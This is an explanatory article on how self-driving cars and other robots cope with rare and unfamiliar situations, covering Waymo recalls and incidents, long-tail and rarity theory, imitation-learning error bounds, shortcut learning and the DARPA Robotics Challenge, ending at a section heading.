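# How autonomous vehicles and other robots handle unusual situations

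## What counts as an unusual situation, and how a robot deals with one

Self-driving vehicles and other robots can work reliably in the conditions their makers built and tested them for but still fail when something differs. On 8 May 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled to it by hand. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the taxi rolled forward and collided with another vehicle. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, published by AutoSpies, takes this account from Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the same outline.

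An officer, an intersection and a passing vehicle are all ordinary for a robotaxi. This case was difficult because the officer's instruction still applied after the officer was out of sight. A situation is unusual for a robot if its training and testing covered it little or not at all, though it may look ordinary to a person.

### From sensing to action

A robot turns what it senses into movement through a sequence of steps. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps for a car as sensing, perception, planning, control and actuation. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) provide raw readings. Perception software uses these to model which objects are near, how they are moving and which patches of road are free. Prediction software, usually counted as part of planning, estimates where other road users will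 go next. The planner picks a path and a speed, control software translates these into steering and braking commands, and the motors and brakes carry them out. A robot arm in a kitchen follows much the same sequence, with joints and a gripper in place of wheels. A robot's policy is the rule that links what it senses to what it does. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all the driving within stated conditions.

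Ullrich and colleagues regard working out what a scene means, the step between perceiving and planning, as much less settled than sensing or path-following. They compare two scenes in which the sensors would mark a similar stretch of road as free. In one, traffic has backed up in the right lane of a highway, and the car can use the open lane. In the other, a school bus waits on the left, a school stands on the right and lessons have just ended, so children may come out between parked cars and even the legal speed may be too fast. The right response can also depend on whether it is a school day or a holiday, which lidar cannot measure. They think human drivers are still better at weighing such context.

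Predicting what other road users will do adds further uncertainty, because nobody can observe their goals. A car tends to drive more aggressively if its planner relies on others reacting to the car's moves, and more cautiously if the planner leaves those reactions out.

Waymo's recall filings show different steps failing separately. A software recall is a formal safety defect report to the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose remedy is a software change, so the cars usually stay where they are. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave two possible reasons why its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. They might fail to recognise the zone, a perception fault, or they might give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, a planning fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns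 cars that could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and then slow down without stopping. In that case perception worked, but the response was wrong. Sensing and braking can also fail, since low sun can overexpose a camera image and ice can make a correct braking command much less effective.

How easily engineers can find the broken step depends on how they built the system. In a modular system, separate pieces of software handle perception, prediction and planning and pass results to one another in fixed formats. Engineers can check each piece against its specification and replace one without validating all the others again. But the planner works only with what perception passes on, so if perception leaves out an object, no later step can account for it. An end-to-end system uses one learned network to turn sensor data into a path or control commands. It doesn't have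 to reduce the scene to a hand-designed format, but engineers have no obvious place to look when something goes wrong, and the network produces an output even for unfamiliar inputs. Ullrich and colleagues describe the modular design, with more and more learned parts inside it, as the current norm. They add that the contrast between the two designs is weakening because prediction and planning increasingly feed into each other, so checking each module by itself catches fewer problems.

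### Operating limits, the long tail and distribution shift

The operational design domain (ODD) of a system is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its maker intends it to operate. SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses the ODD to help sort driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, and at Levels 1 and 2 the system assists with steering, speed or both while the person keeps watching the road. A Level 3 system drives by itself in stated conditions, but a person must take over when it signals. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its ODD and has to bring the vehicle to safety by itself. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel is a Level 4 vehicle. A Level 5 system also drives by itself, but without limits on where and when.

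Operators can respond to a failure by shrinking the ODD, which keeps the cars away from the situation but doesn't improve their ability to handle it. Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps before it had a full remedy for the flood defect, and NHTSA recorded that every affected car had this interim change by 20 April 2026. In November 2026 the company took its cars off US freeways while it worked on how they handle closed lanes.

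Many unusual situations still arise inside the ODD. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, note that a written ODD may not capture every scenario it contains, and they define edge cases as statistical outliers at its boundaries. These belong to the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough that a robot, or at least a fleet, meets them regularly. The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether the system handles them safely. Engineers can test the known, unsafe scenarios and fix how the system handles them, but the unknown, unsafe ones first appear in service unless simulation or randomised testing reveals them earlier.

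A more exact definition starts from the training data. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, take a sensor reading x, such as a camera image, together with its correct label y. They call the pair a corner case if its probability under the training set D is close to zero:

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

A situation can be unusual in two ways. Something new may appear in one part of an otherwise ordinary image, as when a model trained on street scenes without aircraft encounters an airplane. Or the whole image may look different even though everything in it is familiar, as in fog. Both are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters. Sensor readings that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and all others are called out-of-distribution.

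Under this definition, a situation is unusual only relative to a particular training set. Once engineers add fog to a system's training data, fog stops being a corner case, but only for that system. The definition also resolves an inconsistency in older classifications, which relied on examples that people find difficult. Schmidt and colleagues observe that one of them lists the traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operated only in traffic jams.

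Because camera images almost never repeat exactly, a detector needs more than the definition to decide which readings are out-of-distribution. It computes a score for each reading, for instance from its distance to the nearest training examples, and flags the reading if the score falls below a threshold. With a stricter threshold, the detector misses fewer real oddities, but the car stops more often for harmless ones. Schmidt and colleagues concede that judging one sample at a time misses cases that depend on earlier moments or prior knowledge. With the hidden police officer, for example, each image after the officer vanished could have been ordinary.

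### Four kinds of unusual situation

Discussions of rare events often run together four things that break different steps and need different repairs.

One kind of unusual situation is an encounter with a rare object. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar animal in front of a car. A kitchen robot that practised on cups and bowls has the same problem when it has to pick up a garlic press. The car's task is in some ways easier, because it can brake for an animal it can't identify as long as it detects something solid, whereas the robot arm has to work out where to grip.

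A situation can also be unusual because familiar objects are arranged in a new way. Any driving system can recognise an ordinary traffic light, but it may not recognise one lying on the back of a lorry. Whether this counts as unusual depends on the software, since a model that recognises objects regardless of their position is unaffected. Outside driving, Hodge and colleagues generate test layouts of obstacles for autonomous systems. They note that an obstacle in a given place may be hazardous only if other obstacles are in particular places too. Testing a mobile robot on one obstacle at a time would never reveal that hazard.

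A third difficulty is that the robot may recognise everything in view but lack the behaviour the situation calls for. Police on some American freeways run traffic breaks, which Hogan describes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody passes and a gap opens ahead for clearing debris. On 6 November 2026 a Waymo car near San Francisco tried to get round the patrol cars during a traffic break, as Police1 reported in *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Hogan had not known the practice either when he first met it, but he slowed down and stayed behind because it was plain that he should not pass a police car swerving with its lights on. A hospital delivery robot might face the same difficulty in a narrow corridor if a team ran towards it with a patient on a trolley. Stopping, its usual response to an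 obstacle, would block the way, so it ought to back into a doorway.

The last kind is a failure of the robot's own parts. A block of dead pixels in a car's camera, or worn pads that let a cup slip from a robot's gripper, can cause an accident in an ordinary street or kitchen. When a sensor breaks, a second sensor may help far more than extra training on rare scenes. It can be hard for the robot to tell the kinds apart, since glare and a failing camera, for example, may both produce pixel values outside the expected range.

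The officer collision is closest to the third kind, because the missing behaviour was to keep obeying an instruction that was no longer visible. The fault behind Waymo's school bus recall was similar. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off.

### Robustness, recovery and fallback

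A robot with narrow competence performs reliably over a fixed range of tasks and conditions. Robustness means that its performance stays acceptable when conditions differ from those of training and testing. Recovery is the separate ability to get out of trouble after performance has failed. A robot arm shows robustness if it grasps an unfamiliar cup at the first attempt, and recovery if it drops the cup, finds it again and picks it up. Scoring only the final result does not show which of the two occurred, and the difference matters when the first failure could injure someone. In the traffic break, the Waymo car eventually stayed behind the police, but only after officers had blocked it with their vehicles, so they were more responsible for the recovery than the car was.

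When an ADS cannot carry on as planned, it needs a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping or pulling over. It may also call on remote assistance, where people elsewhere answer the vehicle's questions or suggest a path, usually without steering it. Stopping is the simplest fallback and is often safe for a single car, but it works less well when many cars stop at once. During the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, Waymo's cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, the standard rule for human drivers, but clusters of them ended up motionless at intersections, according to Thubron in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*.

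### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo runs a large driverless taxi service in the United States. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put its fleet at 4,000 vehicles in October, and the two recalls Waymo filed on 19 November appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In September the company was operating in 15 cities across eight states and completing more than half a million paid rides a week, according to *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (UA.News). Unnamed people familiar with the company's plans said it aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Ramirez) says that Waymo has also announced services in London, Tokyo, Singapore and Canada. Other companies also run robotaxi services,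 including Zoox and Tesla in the United States and Baidu in China, so the industry as a whole is larger than Waymo's figures.

A large fleet regularly encounters situations that a human driver might not meet in a lifetime. At half a million rides a week, a situation that arises once in 100,000 rides turns up about five times a week. With five times as many cars, each doing the same number of rides, it would turn up about 25 times a week.

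### The kinds of evidence

Evidence on how robots cope comes from theory, a public robotics contest, controlled tests, trials of remedies, case reports, observation of the people who back up the machines, and crash statistics. These sources can give different results without any being wrong, because they count different things. Between 1 October and 9 November 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in eleven closed-lane incidents on freeways, and the company reported no collision or injury in any of them. A count of injury crashes would therefore include none of these incidents. California's Department of Motor Vehicles looked at repeated entries into active construction zones and, as Rivers reported, declared the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety".

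A single event can support two interpretations. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. This is a known danger of driving near schools and hardly an unusual situation. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) that NHTSA opened an investigation, while Waymo presented the event as a demonstration of safety. Its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison covers only the braking and leaves open whether a careful driver who saw the other children, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars would have been doing 17 mph.

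## Theory: why rare situations stay hard

Unfamiliar situations could take very long to run out, or never quite do so, even for a large robotaxi fleet that records many odd events and whose engineers can turn each one into training data. There are four theoretical reasons for this. First, new kinds of event may keep turning up however many an operator has logged. Second, a neural network learns little from an event that makes up a millionth of its data. Third, a policy that copies human drivers can drift into positions that no human driver got into. Fourth, a model can pass its tests by relying on a cue that stops working elsewhere. Each argument depends on assumptions that fit some systems better than others, so none proves that a self-driving car must fail.

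### How many kinds of event are still to come

Suppose an operator logs unusual events and sorts them into kinds, such as a mattress on the road or a funeral procession. Simple frequencies can't be used to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a kind that isn't in the log. As *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, they assign zero probability to any kind not yet observed.

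Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good solved this problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published the solution in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

P(next event is of a new kind) ≈ N1 / N

where N is the number of events in the log and N1 is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once. To see why it works, pick one event from the log at random and compare it with all the others. It is new relative to them only if nothing else in the log is of its kind, and the chance of picking such a one-off is N1/N. The next real event is in nearly the same position as the one picked.

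If a log of 10,000 unusual events includes 400 of kinds that appear only once, the estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is 400/10,000, or 4%. A fleet that meets 500 unusual events a day would then meet about 20 of kinds that aren't in the log.

A robot may still handle a new kind of event well. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split a model's overall accuracy into two parts:

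accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy where data are plentiful + B × accuracy where data are thin

B is the share of situations with too few examples. In the hypothetical fleet, B is the 4% with no examples. If the cars cope with 80% of new kinds of event, they mishandle about four such events a day, even if they handle everything in the log perfectly. The engineers can lower that number by logging more kinds, which shrinks B, or by making the cars better at handling kinds they have no data on.

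Logging more kinds eventually works, under certain conditions. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that the probability of a new kind of failure never rises during testing and eventually approaches zero. They assume that the system stays the same, that the test cases come from the same mix of situations as later use, and that the possible outputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite. But the proof puts no limit on how long this takes. They point out that, before any data come in, nobody can rule out a distribution so spread out that the probability stays near 1.

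Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit from the failures that testers have observed. The limit remains valid even if a developer checks it after every test and stops testing once it is low enough. A developer who did this with the plain Good-Turing estimate could stop when the estimate was low only by chance. Li and colleagues tried the method on records of AI coding agents, so how well it works on driving logs is an open question.

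### The heavy tail ceiling

A distribution has a heavy tail if its rare kinds together make up a large share of all events. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) uses two invented cases to show how much this matters for testing. In both, a vehicle meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average, and the developer tests for a billion miles and fixes every kind of surprise that comes up. The cases differ only in how many kinds of surprise exist.

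| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Kinds found in testing | All, about ten times each | About 1%, nearly all of them once |
| After the fixes | With luck, no surprises left | One surprise per 1.01 million miles |
| Good-Turing estimate from the test log | Close to 0 | About 99% |

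With 100,000 kinds, the developer repairs about a thousand faults and the vehicle becomes 1% safer. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, calls this limit the heavy tail ceiling. The last row of the table comes from applying the Good-Turing estimate to his numbers and is not his own result. It shows that a developer could use the test log to tell the two cases apart, even though the vehicles had identical accident rates before the fixes.

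Some real surprises are more common than others, so any real fleet would fall somewhere between the two cases. Early fixes would help a lot, and later ones would help less and less. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and his summary of the argument, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), says only that a heavy tail "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety by driving until something fails and then fixing it.

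Engineers can aim, more modestly, to see every kind of situation that occurs above some chosen frequency. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats this as a coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many packets of cards someone must buy to complete a set. For a single category that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, about 30,000 recorded scenarios give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Seeing every such category takes more recordings. The method gives no assurance about situations rarer than the chosen frequency, and these could account for all the danger in Koopman's case with 100,000 kinds.

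*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the argument to the search for unknown, unsafe scenarios under ISO 21448. If the tail is heavy, finding enough of these scenarios could also be too expensive, even if all the evidence on the known hazards suggests that the vehicle is ready.

### What counts as a new kind

The 4% in the hypothetical log depends partly on how finely the operator sorts events. Finer sorting produces more one-offs, since a mattress on a wet road could count as a different kind of event from a mattress on a dry one. Pal and colleagues measured this effect with wearable motion sensors. They first sorted their recordings into 14 activities, then divided the same recordings into 78 states by sensor tilt and movement intensity. The share of situations with little data rose.

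Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes already in place wouldn't have prevented it. By this test, the two mattresses are one kind if the same braking rule deals with both. The number of kinds then depends on how general the fixes are, so a developer whose fixes each cover a wide range of cases faces a shorter tail than one who patches cases one at a time.

Fine distinctions sometimes matter, though. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the correct behaviour depends on how they are combined. Ten scene features with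 five possible values each give almost ten million combinations, so a developer can have plenty of data on every feature and none on most combinations.

### Why a network learns little from rare events

Even a well-known danger can be hard to learn if it is rare enough. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this the curse of rarity. They consider the shape of the distribution's tail "not essential" to the problem, which would exist even if there were only one kind of dangerous event.

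The difficulty comes from how neural networks learn. At each training step, the software works out how each example in a batch would change the network's parameters, then applies the average change. This average estimates the gradient, the direction in which the network improves. Liu and Feng assume that ordinary driving contributes nothing to the safety part of the gradient on average. Each ordinary example still pushes the parameters in some direction, but these pushes cancel out over time, so they act as noise. If one example in a million is safety-critical and each batch holds 1,000 examples, about 999 batches in 1,000 contain no safety-critical examples and contribute only noise.

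Liu and Feng compare the usual gradient estimate with one that ignores the ordinary examples. Both are right on average, but they differ in variance, which measures how far an estimate scatters around the right value:

variance using all examples ≥ (1/p) × variance using only the critical ones

Here p is the share of critical examples. If p is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger, and offsetting that by averaging would take a million times as many examples. Liu and Feng describe the growth as exponential because they define rarity as a logarithm, the number of zeros in 1/p. In terms of p itself, the variance grows in proportion to 1/p.

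The factor of 1/p also assumes that critical and ordinary examples produce gradients of about the same size. Liu and Feng expect this to hold roughly at the start of training, when the parameters are random. It seems less likely later on, because a network that has mastered ordinary driving should make its largest errors on rare events. If the squared gradients from critical examples were a hundred times larger than those from ordinary ones, the factor of a million would fall to about ten thousand. That would still be a serious handicap, but the theorem doesn't determine its size for a real system.

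The problem gets worse as cars get safer, because they produce fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Liu and Feng also report that existing methods for imbalanced data usually handle ratios of common to rare examples below a thousand to one, but the ratios in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to one.

The theorem also suggests training on the critical examples alone, but someone then has to decide which examples are critical. In an earlier preprint, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng argued that crashes aren't enough and that the network also needs near misses, so that it can compare failures with successful escapes. Much of a crash recording is useless too, since the drive may have been uneventful until the danger appeared.

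Engineers can select examples this way for a danger they know, such as a child running out from behind a parked car, and they can simulate more. They can't select examples of a danger nobody has thought of. The curse of rarity is therefore a problem of training method for known dangers, but the heavy tail argument still applies to unknown ones.

### How small mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations

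A robot can also get into an unusual situation through its own mistakes. In imitation learning, engineers record what a human expert does and train a policy to do the same. The recordings show only the situations the expert got into. A good driver rarely lets the car drift half a metre towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back. Once the policy lets the car drift that far, the situation is out of distribution, even on an ordinary street. A robot arm has the same problem if it nudges a cup away from where the human demonstrator always kept it.

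Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose that a task takes T steps and that the policy chooses wrongly with probability ε at each step, as measured in the expert's situations. Let every wrong step cost 1. If the robot always returned to familiar ground at once, the expected cost would be

ε × T

But in the worst case the robot never gets back, and every step after the first mistake is wrong as well. The first mistake comes at any particular step with probability of at most ε, and it spoils at most T steps. Adding this up over the T steps at which it could happen gives

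ε × T × T = εT²

For a policy that makes ten decisions a second, a run of 100 seconds has T = 1,000 steps. With an error rate of one in ten thousand (ε = 0.0001), the first formula gives 0.1 wrong steps per run and the second gives up to 100.

The figure of 100 is an upper bound, and even a policy that never recovers does somewhat better. About 90% of its runs contain no mistakes. In the rest, the first mistake comes halfway through on average and spoils the remaining 500 or so steps, which works out to about 48 spoiled steps per run overall. Many real mistakes are also easy to correct. If the robot takes five steps to recover each time, the average falls to about 0.5. The argument applies most strongly where mistakes are hard to undo, as when a car has entered a flooded lane or a gripper has dropped a glass.

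Training on the learner's own mistakes changes the result. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed letting the partly trained policy act and recording the situations it gets into. An expert then labels each one with the correct action, the engineers add these examples to the training data, and the cycle repeats. The error rate ε now refers to situations that the policy itself reaches. If any single mistake costs the expert at most u to put right, the bound becomes

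u × ε × T

which grows in proportion to T as long as u stays fixed. The method requires an expert who can say what to do in positions that experts normally avoid, and a safe place, often a simulator, in which to make the mistakes. It teaches recovery from the policy's habitual errors. It provides no examples of a traffic break or a funeral procession unless one happens to turn up during those runs.

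### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The arguments so far concern situations missing from the data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a failure that can occur even when training examples are plentiful and test scores are excellent. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on the training data, and on test data from the same source, but not under other conditions. For example, one network recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach, because it relies on the background. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients.

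Shortcuts arise because training rewards correct answers however the model reaches them. Suppose a hospital robot learns to give way to staff, and in 999 of every 1,000 training images the staff wear blue while everyone else wears other colours. A model that looks only for blue is right 99.9% of the time. The training data barely favours the intended rule over the colour rule, and colour is easier to learn. The model would score the same on test images from that hospital, so the test can't reveal the problem. In a hospital where blue has nothing to do with who works there, the robot may do no better than guessing.

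More data from the same hospital would only strengthen the colour rule. The engineers would need images that separate the two cues, such as staff in green and visitors in blue, but they would have to suspect the shortcut before they knew to collect them. Koopman's team found this kind of fault in an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained no rain or construction zones.

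The concept explains how a model can score high on tests and then fail suddenly, but it doesn't predict how often that happens. A large and varied training set breaks many accidental links between cues on its own. Finding out which cues a particular model relies on requires changing them one at a time and observing the result.

### Replies to the pessimistic arguments

Real events have features in common, but the strict version of the long tail argument treats every new kind of event as unrelated to all the earlier ones, like a coupon of a new colour. Someone who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still knows that it is large and solid and that other drivers will swerve round it. Liu and Feng observe that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, which would be impossible if they needed examples of every kind of event. In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*,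 Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) expect large models pretrained on text and images to give vehicles similar background knowledge. In their example, a system that sees a ball roll into the street could infer that a child may follow, and so slow down early.

If this works, it raises accuracy where there is little data. The hypothetical fleet that mishandles 20% of new kinds of situation makes four mistakes a day. At 2% it would make one every two or three days, without having logged any more kinds. But the example of the ball and the child is common in driving lessons and probably appears many times in the text such models learn from, so it doesn't show that a model can reason about something new. Resemblance can also mislead, as with the two stop signs on poles. Yu and colleagues add that nobody has yet reconciled slow, deliberate reasoning with the need to control a vehicle within milliseconds.

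Another reply is that a robot doesn't need a separate response for every surprise. A rule to brake for anything solid in the path applies to sofas, mattresses and unfamiliar animals. Koopman's slides describe a way to build such a default into a system. A learned component, the "doer", proposes what to do, and a simpler conventional program, the "checker", tests each proposal against a region of behaviour that engineers have specified as safe. If the vehicle leaves that region, the checker triggers a fallback. The engineers can make the region smaller than it needs to be, which keeps the checker simple but causes some unnecessary stops.

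Such a checker could make a heavy tail much less dangerous, because 100,000 kinds of surprise may call for only a handful of safe responses. But it relies on perception, which Koopman considers the hardest part of the vehicle to verify. It also enforces only the limits that someone wrote down. A rule against hitting solid objects wouldn't have kept Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, since the road beside a bus can be physically clear. And when the right response is to slow down or ask for help, the system has to detect that something is unusual. Koopman warns that learned models tend to be overconfident in unusual situations.

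People also fail in situations that are new to them, so machines shouldn't be held to a standard of perfection. Koopman thinks it is more useful to ask whether developers can catch enough unusual cases for the public to accept the remaining risk. He thinks drivers often cope because they sense that something is wrong and slow down before they understand what it is. He once slowed down because he saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and the scene felt risky. The dog turned out to be standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see and would have driven into.

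Even if autonomous cars and human drivers are equally skilled on average, cars with the same software tend to misjudge the same situations, whereas people misjudge different ones. A single software flaw can therefore cause the same mistake in many cities in the same week. However, one successful fix reaches every car, while each human driver has to learn the lesson separately.

### How heavy the real tail is

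The formulas give very different forecasts depending on the shape of the tail, and theory alone can't determine that shape. Suppose the hypothetical log grows from 10,000 events to 100,000, which takes about six months at 500 a day. If there were about 3,100 kinds in total, all equally common, the 4% share of new kinds would fall practically to zero. A heavier tail might follow a power law, in which the share of new kinds shrinks in proportion to

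N^−(1 − a)

where a lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for heavier tails. With a = 0.5, the share falls to about 1.3%, and the fleet still meets about six events of new kinds a day. With a = 0.9, it falls only to 3.2%, or about 16 a day. All three tails are consistent with the 400 one-offs in the original log.

An operator could narrow this down by tracking the share of one-offs as its log grows, if it kept the same definition of a kind throughout. Koopman estimates that an acceptable level of remaining risk is "easily a decade away", if developers can reach it at all. This is his judgement of the industry, informed by recent robotaxi incidents, and it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

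Even a good measurement would hold only for the roads it came from. Customs, vehicles and road layouts change, and a fleet that moves to a new city faces a different mix of events. A falling count of one-offs in Phoenix or San Francisco would be a poor guide to how many new kinds of event Waymo's cars will meet in London or Tokyo.

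## A public contest: the DARPA Robotics Challenge of 2012 to 2015

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a contest for robots that could do physical jobs in a disaster zone. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched it in 2012. According to Science News' *Humanoid robot tops other bots in defense agency’s challenge*, the agency was responding to the lack of robots able to help after the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011. The contest is useful evidence on robustness because the robots' engineers did not control the test. Leading teams practised on copies of the course, then competed in public on a site DARPA had set up.

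DARPA had already used this format for cars. On 13 March 2004 it held a 150-mile race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, with a prize of $1 million. Fifteen vehicles qualified and none finished. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle got furthest, covering a little over seven miles before it ran off course on a hairpin bend and got stuck on an embankment. Others stopped because of jammed brakes, broken axles or faulty satellite navigation. Some followed their satellite waypoints accurately but didn't sense the obstacles in between, while others detected obstacles that weren't there.

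Five vehicles finished a second desert race in 2005, according to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*. In 2007, driverless cars drove through a mock city without remote control. The robots in the 2015 contest had human operators throughout, so their scores measure how well people and machines performed together.

### The trials and the finals

At the trials in Florida in December 2013, 16 teams had half an hour for each task and could reset their robots in between, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*. Cables supplied power, operators stayed in constant contact with the robots, and safety ropes caught any robot that fell. The teams also knew the size and position of every valve and piece of debris beforehand, according to Boston Engineering, which led DARPA's evaluation team. Even so, only three teams got more than half of the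 32 points, and only four scored anything for driving. The winner, Schaft, scored 27 points, according to Vision Systems Design's *Google’s Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge*. A team from the South Korean university KAIST scored 8 but went on to win the finals, in which Schaft did not compete.

The finals took place in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015, with 23 teams. A robot had to drive a small utility vehicle along a short course, climb out, open a door and go through it. Inside, it had to turn a circular valve through 360 degrees, cut a hole in a sheet of drywall and do a surprise task. It then crossed either a field of tilted cinder blocks or a heap of light debris, and climbed four stairs. Each of the eight tasks earned one point. Teams had one hour to finish the course and made one run each day. Their better run decided their place, and the faster time broke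 ties. The robots had no safety ropes. If people had to step in to help a robot, its team lost ten minutes.

DARPA also degraded the radio link on purpose. According to Robohub's *Don’t be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA’s Robotics Challenge* (2015), once a robot had gone through the door, its operators had a steady connection of only 9,600 bits per second. At that speed, a one-megabyte camera image would have taken about 14 minutes to arrive. The operators also got one-second bursts at 300 megabits per second, up to 30 seconds apart. DARPA's equipment dropped some packets of data and delivered others in the wrong order.

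The slow connection was enough to report the angles of the robot's joints. Many operators therefore worked with an old three-dimensional scan of the room and watched a simulated robot move inside it. This went wrong when the software placed the robot incorrectly in the scan. Boston Engineering describes robots that made grasping motions for the valve while the wheel was beside the hand.

The surprise task involved a lever on the first day. On the second, the robot had to move an electrical plug from one socket to another. DARPA told the teams the task the day before each run, and most had already guessed both, as Ackerman and Guizzo report in *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, an eyewitness account for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Teams quickly built copies of the switches and plugs in their garages and practised on them. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest for DARPA, said that the agency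 had made these tasks easier after a rehearsal at which no team practised without ropes.

The small variation had an effect. The lever took an average of 5 minutes 36 seconds and the plug 11 minutes 25 seconds. Boston Engineering recorded critical incidents other than falls and resets in 14.3% of lever attempts and 29.6% of plug attempts. A dropped plug hung near the robot's knees, where no team had planned to reach for it, and the evaluators saw no robot try to pick one up again.

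### Results

Three teams completed all eight tasks, and KAIST's account of its win lists their times. Three of the leading teams used Atlas, a two-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. DARPA lent Atlas robots to six teams so that they could concentrate on software.

| Place | Team | Robot | Points (of 8) | Time (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KAIST | DRC-Hubo: two legs, with wheels at the knees | 8 | 44:28 |
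| 2 | IHMC Robotics | Atlas: two legs | 8 | 50:26 |
| 3 | Tartan Rescue | CHIMP: four limbs with tracks | 8 | 55:15 |
| 4 | NimbRo Rescue | Momaro: four legs with wheels | 7 | 34:00 |
| 5 | RoboSimian | RoboSimian: four limbs, plus wheels | 7 | 47:59 |
| 6 | MIT | Atlas: two legs | 7 | 50:25 |
| 7 | WPI-CMU | Atlas: two legs | 7 | 56:06 |

Ten of the 23 teams got more than half the points, and four got none.

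Two runs per team are too few to make the exact ranking meaningful. KAIST won but was only sixth after the first day, according to Computerworld's *South Korean team surges past rivals win DARPA bot battle*. IHMC's robot fell twice on the first day and completed every task on the second. KAIST told Ackerman and Guizzo that its robot could finish the course in 28 minutes in practice, so its winning run took almost 60% longer. Some of the difference may reflect caution rather than failure, since a fall in public had far worse consequences than a fall in the laboratory.

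Wheels and tracks helped robots avoid falling. Seven teams had robots that could hold a pose that kept them upright without active balancing. Boston Engineering found that these robots fell in 2.4% of their attempts to move around the course, compared with 10.3% for the others. They never fell while handling objects, whereas the others fell in 6.7% of attempts. The evaluators' significance tests seem to treat every attempt as independent, but one badly built robot could account for many of the falls, so the percentages are less certain than they look. Two of the seven stable robots scored no points.

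The course favoured them too. Its floors were mostly flat, and the debris was so light that a heavy robot could push through it. No team had to clear it by hand, although the winning team had prepared to. Robots could choose between the debris and the cinder blocks, which they couldn't do at a real disaster site. Ackerman and Guizzo noticed that no legged robot tried the debris and no wheeled robot tried the cinder blocks.

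### How much the robots did by themselves

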